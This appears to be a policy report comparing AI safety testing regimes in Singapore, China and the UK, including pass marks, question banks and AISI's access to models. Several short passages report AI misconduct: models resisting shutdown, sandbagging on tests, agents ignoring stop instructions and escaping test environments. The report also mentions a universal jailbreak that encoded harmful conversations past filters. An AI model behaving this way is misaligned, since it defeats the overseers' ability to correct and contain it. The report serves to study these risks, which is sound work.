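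Much of that work came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, from ten industries including banking and healthcare, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live. An outside firm had to test the application itself; testing only the model inside it or checking the company's paperwork did not count.

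Participants found it hard to decide what to test. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content, and usually had to write their own test data. Most relied on human reviewers, LLM judges or both. The foundation recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final answers, particularly for agents. The Singapore Economic Development Board reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

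The pilot provides good evidence of the practical problems testers face, but weaker evidence that their tests predict harm, because showing that would require following the applications after release.

### Why an application can score differently from its model

An application combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions), filters, and often a collection of documents to consult. AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why testing the model alone is not enough. First, acceptable risk depends on context, and a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk. Second, an application is more complex than its model, and every added part can fail.

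Suppose a shop's chatbot searches the company's policies before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search finds the right document 85% of the time. The model answers correctly 98% of the time with the right document and is always wrong without it. The chatbot's accuracy is therefore 0.85 × 0.98, or about 83%. A test that supplied the right documents would have given 98%.

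An application can also be safer than its model if its filters catch harmful answers. Testing the application better reflects what customers experience, but thousands of companies can use the results of a test on a widely used model. A company therefore has reason to look at the developer's results first and then test whatever it has added.

### The tests in the Starter Kit

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turns this experience into voluntary guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the 2025 consultation draft covered four risks. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, added bias in decision making.

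| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Does it answer correctly within its subject and decline questions outside it? | Document search |
| Bias in decision making | Do results differ between groups? Does changing only a person's sex, for example, change the decision? | Model, system prompt, input filters |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content does it produce, and how easily? Does it refuse too much? | Filters, system prompt |
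| Data leakage | What sensitive data does it reveal, and how easily? Does it refuse too much? | Filters, system prompt |
| Adversarial prompts | Does it resist attacks typed by a user, or hidden in material it reads? | Filters, system prompt |

To test the shop's chatbot for inaccuracy, the testers write questions with model answers. One question is about returning a pair of headphones. The model answer makes five claims: the customer can get a refund, must return the headphones within 14 days, pays for shipping, gets the full price back, and receives it within a week. The chatbot replies that the customer can get a refund, has 30 days, gets the full price back and receives it within a week. The testers split this reply into its four claims and check each one. Three are correct, which gives two scores:

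- precision = correct claims ÷ claims in the reply = 3/4 = 75%
- completeness = correct claims ÷ claims in the model answer = 3/5 = 60%

IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, because users can follow up if something is missing. This reasoning applies less well here, because a customer who has not heard about the shipping charge has no reason to ask about it.

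The testers then check where the chatbot got the 30-day figure. If the search returned last year's policy, the reply was "grounded", meaning a document supported it, but still wrong. The shop should delete the old policy, since a better model would repeat the mistake. If the search returned the current policy, the model misread it or made the figure up. The testers also ask questions unrelated to the shop, which the chatbot should decline to answer.

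IMDA advises at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It is also developing benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts and harmful content, with versions for South-East Asia to follow. In late 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries worked in their own languages. The results showed the need for regional tests. Cultural bias appeared in everyday use as well as under attack, and gender bias was the most common kind.

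### Choosing a pass mark in Singapore

IMDA tells organisations to choose their own pass mark before testing, rather than setting a universal one. They can base it on how well people, similar products or an earlier version of the application do the same job. For illegal content and high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures on the benchmark.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which an agency can change. A single failure that could seriously mislead citizens calls for investigation, even if the application scores 99%.

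A hard gate is less strict than it sounds, because a test with no failures does not rule out rare ones. IMDA acknowledges this but underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. A footnote in the Starter Kit gives roughly 10,000 as the number needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but the correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate is only about 63%.

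### China's question banks and pass marks

China's main testing standard for generative AI is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. TC260-003 already required providers to carry out safety assessments, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024).

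The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its link to the filing system gives it force. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must file with the authorities before a public launch, and the standard's introduction lists filing among the kinds of work it supports.

For the model's output, the standard's reference method requires three tests:

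| Test | Question bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | At least 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

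Providers must update the banks at least once a month. A model that misses any of these marks is non-compliant on output safety and would presumably be hard to file. The standard also bars providers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

China's 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter has changed it. Singapore's tests of finished applications include the effect of filters, so a chatbot that relies on them could pass in Singapore and fail in China. The Chinese standard also requires protections for the service as a whole, including checks on what users type.

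### What the 90% mark can show

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points either way. A model with a true rate of 89% would reach the 90% mark about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would miss it about 12% of the time. Requiring a model to pass both the human and the software check makes a lucky pass less likely. If the two samples were independent, the 89% model would pass both about 3% of the time.

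The way the mark combines different risks is a bigger problem than sampling error. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 on each of several serious risks. A model could fail every question on three of these risks, including the promotion of terrorism, and still score about 92.5% if it got everything else right. A hard gate like Singapore's would stop such a model from passing.

The standard also does not set how difficult the questions must be. Each provider can build its own question bank, so one company might ask directly for illegal material while another disguises its requests. The rules for the banks do not mention jailbreaks. Two models may therefore both score 93% on tests of very different difficulty.

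Providers can also train their models to pass the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again, but it does not tell providers to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A provider that reused them could get an inflated score, as with any contaminated benchmark. The monthly updates help only if the new questions are different enough from the old ones. Regulators could largely solve the problem by testing with their own secret questions.

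### Political content

Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the country's image, but also risks that many other countries test for, such as promoting violence. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of these eight risks and on each of nine kinds of discrimination, but only 20 on each of the others, such as violations of privacy.

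A model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The 5% limit on refusals therefore discourages needless caution, as Anthropic's advice on refusals does, but it also makes the model answer political questions in a way that the state accepts.

A high Chinese score thus partly measures compliance with the state's limits on speech, so a foreign buyer should not read it as a general safety score. It also provides little evidence about the dangers that American and European frontier testing focuses on, since none of the 31 risks is specifically about help with hacking or biological weapons. Singapore's Litmus also has a category for political content, though its purpose is to keep government chatbots from embarrassing the agencies that run them.

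### Newer Chinese work on frontier risks

Other Chinese projects cover much more than harmful answers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which also produced GB/T 45654, covers risks from agents, robots and automated cyberattacks. It describes models that refuse to shut down, deliberately do worse when they detect a test, or break out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. It also includes a separate framework for managing agent risks. A question bank cannot detect most of this behaviour because it tests what a model writes rather than what the model does with tools.

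China's industry ministry is building a safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests, including jailbreaks, with human oversight. It is to cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 lists the same number of each, and the centre helped draft that standard, so the two lists may well be the same. If so, the project would improve how China tests for these risks without adding to the list.

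Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and other bodies have already tested models for a wider range of risks. Their benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 94 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to self-replication. Nearly all of the 22 models tested did well on familiar harmful content. They did much worse on the risks of autonomous agents, scientific misuse, manipulation and loss of control. In agent tasks, some ignored human instructions to stop.

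Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have covered the older, better-defined risks in their training data and defences, and that models have partly learned to avoid suspicious words rather than to recognise harmful intentions. The jailbreak results support this. Meta's Llama models looked safe when the researchers made harmful requests directly, but the requests succeeded at least several times as often when the researchers added jailbreaks. Claude models resisted jailbreaks much better. Developers have since replaced many of the 22 models, so the rankings are out of date, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about any pass mark based on familiar questions.

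### Fixed marks or local judgement

An official can enforce a numerical pass mark without being an expert in evaluation, and a company knows in advance what it has to achieve. This would appeal to many governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than for technical evaluation and verification. But officials can check a score more easily than they can check the test that produced it. CSET, which translated GB/T 45654 into English, also considers it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

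Singapore can adapt its advice more easily. IMDA added a fifth risk to the Starter Kit after consultation, and AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate framework for agents, which gained real-world case studies in May 2026. Companies also have less reason to train their models to do well on a voluntary test, since no filing depends on the score. But a company can ignore the Starter Kit, or follow it and choose a pass mark of 60%. Participants in the assurance pilot wanted an accreditation scheme for testers, which would make the results more credible but would not oblige anyone to commission a test.

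Governments could combine the two approaches by setting fixed limits for a few severe failures and letting companies set and justify their own pass marks for matters such as how accurately a model describes a refund policy. The tests for severe failures would count each risk separately and use secret questions. Regulators would need enough expertise to write good questions and replace them often.

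## The United Kingdom and the international network

The United Kingdom relies on AISI, a government institute that tests models when their developers agree to provide them. The country has neither China's pass marks nor the EU's legal duty to evaluate models. AISI belongs to the International Network, whose members have run joint tests to find out how consistently governments can measure the same thing.

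### What AISI tests, and when

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart has an annual budget of about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year, lists four areas of testing: misuse (mainly chemical and biological weapons and hacking), effects on people and society, the ability of agents to act without oversight, and the strength of safeguards. The institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems.

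It tests models both before and after release. Ideally, it would also retest a model whenever the risk might have changed, for example when a developer adds web search or someone publishes a better scaffold. To cope with short deadlines, AISI planned three tiers of testing:

| Tier | Methods | Time needed | When AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report | To spot possible concerns quickly |
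| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | When light tests suggest a relevant gain in ability |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard result |

Testing a model through all three tiers could take more than a month. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough time for the light tests but not the full sequence.

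A mistake in an early tier also carries into the later ones. If light tests flagged 80% of dangerous models and standard tests caught 90% of those, 28% of dangerous models would never reach the deepest tests. AISI called it an open question how often the lighter tests miss something. It described the tiers as a pilot, so its practice may have changed since.

### What happens to the findings

AISI works with developers to assess their safeguards and suggests improvements, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another ministerial statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), says that AISI has tested more than 30 models and that companies have used its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

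In its account of working with AISI and CAISI, Anthropic says that government testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safeguards. It encoded harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters did not detect them. Anthropic then redesigned the safeguard to fix the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack. The case shows that voluntary testing can improve a product, but not how often it does. Companies have more reason to publicise the faults they fix than the AISI advice they ignore.

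AISI's published results suggest that safeguards have improved but remain imperfect. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* summarises AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing. The time AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

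The government also uses AISI's work. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for advanced AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model it considers dangerous. It has said the science is too immature for a certificate of safety. That is a good reason not to issue certificates, but it does not explain why developers should be free to refuse a test.

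### Access that developers can withdraw

Doubts about AISI's access to models arose soon after it was founded. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* describes how a parliamentary committee was concerned in 2024 by reports that some developers had not provided models for testing before release, despite promising to do so at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

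In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI regained access after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

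Even a temporary delay can limit AISI's testing before release. If a developer sets aside six weeks for outside testing and US agencies take the first 30 days, AISI would have 12 days left, enough for light tests and perhaps part of the standard tier. If the developer sets aside only a month, AISI would have to test the model after release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to become less dependent on early access. They suggest it help British testing firms by maintaining Inspect, its free evaluation software, and by advising on requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that meet those requirements. This would help with the shortage of qualified evaluators, but certified firms would still need developers to give them access.

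### The Commons committee's report

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, called for legal powers. Its *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

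Three of the gaps concern evaluation directly. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the evidence MPs heard and what they recommend:

| Gap | Present position | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Developers decide whether outside evaluators see a model | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators "meaningful access" |
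| Independent verification | Companies set different safety thresholds and judge whether their own models meet them | A regulator can require independent checks of safety claims |
| Evidence before release | No law requires a safety assessment that outsiders have examined | Such an assessment is compulsory for high-risk systems, with a new one after any material change |

The last rule resembles the EU Code's duty to update an assessment when, for example, a new tool makes a model more capable.

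The other gaps include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and safeguards for models that developers cannot recall. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Bill would create a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for a statutory oversight body, as IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports.

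Keeping the regulator separate from AISI has a practical advantage, because AISI depends on developers telling it about weaknesses, and they might tell it less if it could ban their products. This advantage would shrink if AISI had to pass everything it learned to the regulator, so the Bill would need to specify what AISI must share.

The committee also wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, with AISI supplying the evidence. Under the EU Code, each company defines its own risk tiers. The British proposal would give that decision to politicians whom voters can remove, but they would still have to define "unacceptable" risk in terms that a test can measure. AISI took on a similar task in its first year, when it began to identify capability thresholds and planned to decide in advance which test results would exceed them.

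### The government's answer

The government appears not to have published a formal reply to the committee by early December. Its established view, which a minister repeated in April, is that the UK should regulate most AI where people use it. For instance, a health regulator would oversee a medical chatbot. This approach works less well for a model that breaks out of a developer's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because no customer is using it yet.

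In a BBC interview in early December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a law that would force developers to accept independent testing. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said the UK could lose access to the leading models under such a law, as most of them come from the United States and China. He considered having "no one to regulate" as bad as having companies but no regulation.

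The risk is real because the UK is a much smaller market than the EU and cannot inspect a laboratory in California without help. A British regulator could ban a product in Britain, but it would struggle to pause a training run abroad. The committee itself notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

However, the September dispute shows that the UK can lose access without passing any law. Some developers also support binding rules. At the October hearing, Anthropic's representative called for mandatory rules and OpenAI's for some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reporting, while Google DeepMind's preferred to discuss standards and Meta's pointed to Britain's existing regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have not committed to the committee's Bill, but their support for rules in principle makes them less likely to leave over a modest testing duty. The government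 could start by giving AISI a right of access to models that companies intend to sell in Britain, and leave the power to stop training for international negotiations.

In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He is pursuing negotiations and wants to reach the agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He has also offered AISI's help to developers and other countries, and AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

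### Testing together

Countries that want to rely on each other's evaluations need to know whether two institutes would get the same result from the same test. The International Network took up this question when its ten members founded it in November 2024.

According to the US government's fact sheet on the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, which means making up facts that are not in a document given to the model. The aim was to find the practical problems of testing across borders before attempting anything larger.

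Singapore led a broader exercise, which the Network describes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an LLM judge marked the answers.

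The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the LLM judge compared with human reviewers. The participants concluded that such tests need translations suited to local culture, clearer instructions for human graders, and more thorough checks of the prompts given to LLM judges.

A third exercise, which the Network describes in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The participants tested open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores, because agent testing was still new.

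The multilingual exercise could not show whether institutes get the same result from an identical test, because the translations and human graders changed with the language. A low score in Telugu might reflect weak safeguards, an awkward translation or stricter graders. But the disagreements between the LLM judge and the human reviewers show that institutes could report different scores even for identical answers.

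Institutes can separate some of these causes by marking each other's work. Suppose two of them send the same 500 English prompts to the same model. Institute A reports that 78% of the answers are safe, and Institute B reports 70%. Each then marks the answers the other collected:

| | Marked by A | Marked by B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected by A | 78% safe | 72% safe |
| Answers collected by B | 76% safe | 70% safe |

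Changing the marker moves the score by 6 points. Changing the set of answers moves it by only 2, and a change that small could easily be chance. The institutes should therefore agree on their marking criteria before they look for differences in how they ran the model. This fits the Network's later advice to mark every model's answers the same way.

### A network without "safety" in its name

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, saying it had refocused on the science behind evaluations. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

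One view is that the Network has narrowed its purpose. Its July 2026 guidance opens with trust and "confident adoption" of AI, and leaves out red teaming, propensity tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who followed the guidance carefully could measure a model's knowledge of chemistry well without learning whether the model would help someone carry out a poisoning.

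The other view is that governments must measure a danger before they can agree what to do about it. The Network's members include the EU, which can fine developers for neglecting their evaluations, and the United States, whose president opposes "robust regulation". They can agree on how to score a model's answers even though they are unlikely to agree soon on how much risk to accept. A shared method would also make it harder for a developer to dismiss one country's alarming result as a quirk of its test.

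The second view better describes what ten governments with such different policies can do together. It justifies leaving decisions about acceptable risk to each member, but it does not justify omitting the tests most closely connected to harm, because red teaming and uplift studies are also forms of measurement. The joint work on jailbreaks, fraud and hacking does not settle the matter, since the Network did it under the old name. The Network says it may cover the missing methods in future publications, which would make the change of name matter much less.
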